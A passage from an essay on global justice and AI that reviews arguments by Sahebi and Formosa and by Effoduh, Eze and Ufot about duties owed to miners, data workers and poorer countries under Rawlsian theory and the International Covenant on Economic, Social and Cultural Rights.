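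Sahebi and Formosa give stronger evidence for the harms to miners and data workers than for the overall balance between rich and poor countries. They cite an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that rich countries drained $242 trillion in resources and labour from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015, 30 times what those countries received in aid. The estimate values poorer countries' work and materials at rich countries' prices, which many economists would dispute. Sahebi and Formosa admit that the minimum levels are hard to set, and that many of the harms from mining apply equally to phones and fridges. Still, a state that leads in AI and profits from dangerous mines would have a duty to the miners even if it owed nobody a share of its windfall.

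In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) start from human rights law and also draw on Rawls, the capabilities approach, and a school of legal scholars who criticise international law from the standpoint of formerly colonised countries. They argue that closing the AI divide is a duty of international cooperation under the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 2(1) commits each state to use the maximum of its available resources, including through international assistance, to realise the treaty's rights over time. Article 15 includes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

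They turn this duty into four tests of any arrangement: who receives the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds local capacity. An export deal that supplied a country with cheap AI but trained nobody there, and gave it no part in writing the standards, would fail the last two. The test about standards is close to Rawls's concern with fair politics. On capacity, some countries have far to go. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and in 2022 about 600 million Africans had no electricity. Effoduh and colleagues suggest putting data centres near renewable power, giving countries access to computing in stages, and using open-weight models.

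Unlike Rawls's duty of assistance, this legal duty would plausibly grow with an AI windfall, because the windfall would increase the leading state's available resources. The treaty does not say how much a state must give to others, and rich governments have long denied that it obliges them to give any particular amount. It binds only the states that ratify it. China ratified it in 2001, but the United States, which now leads in AI, signed it in 1977 and has never ratified it.
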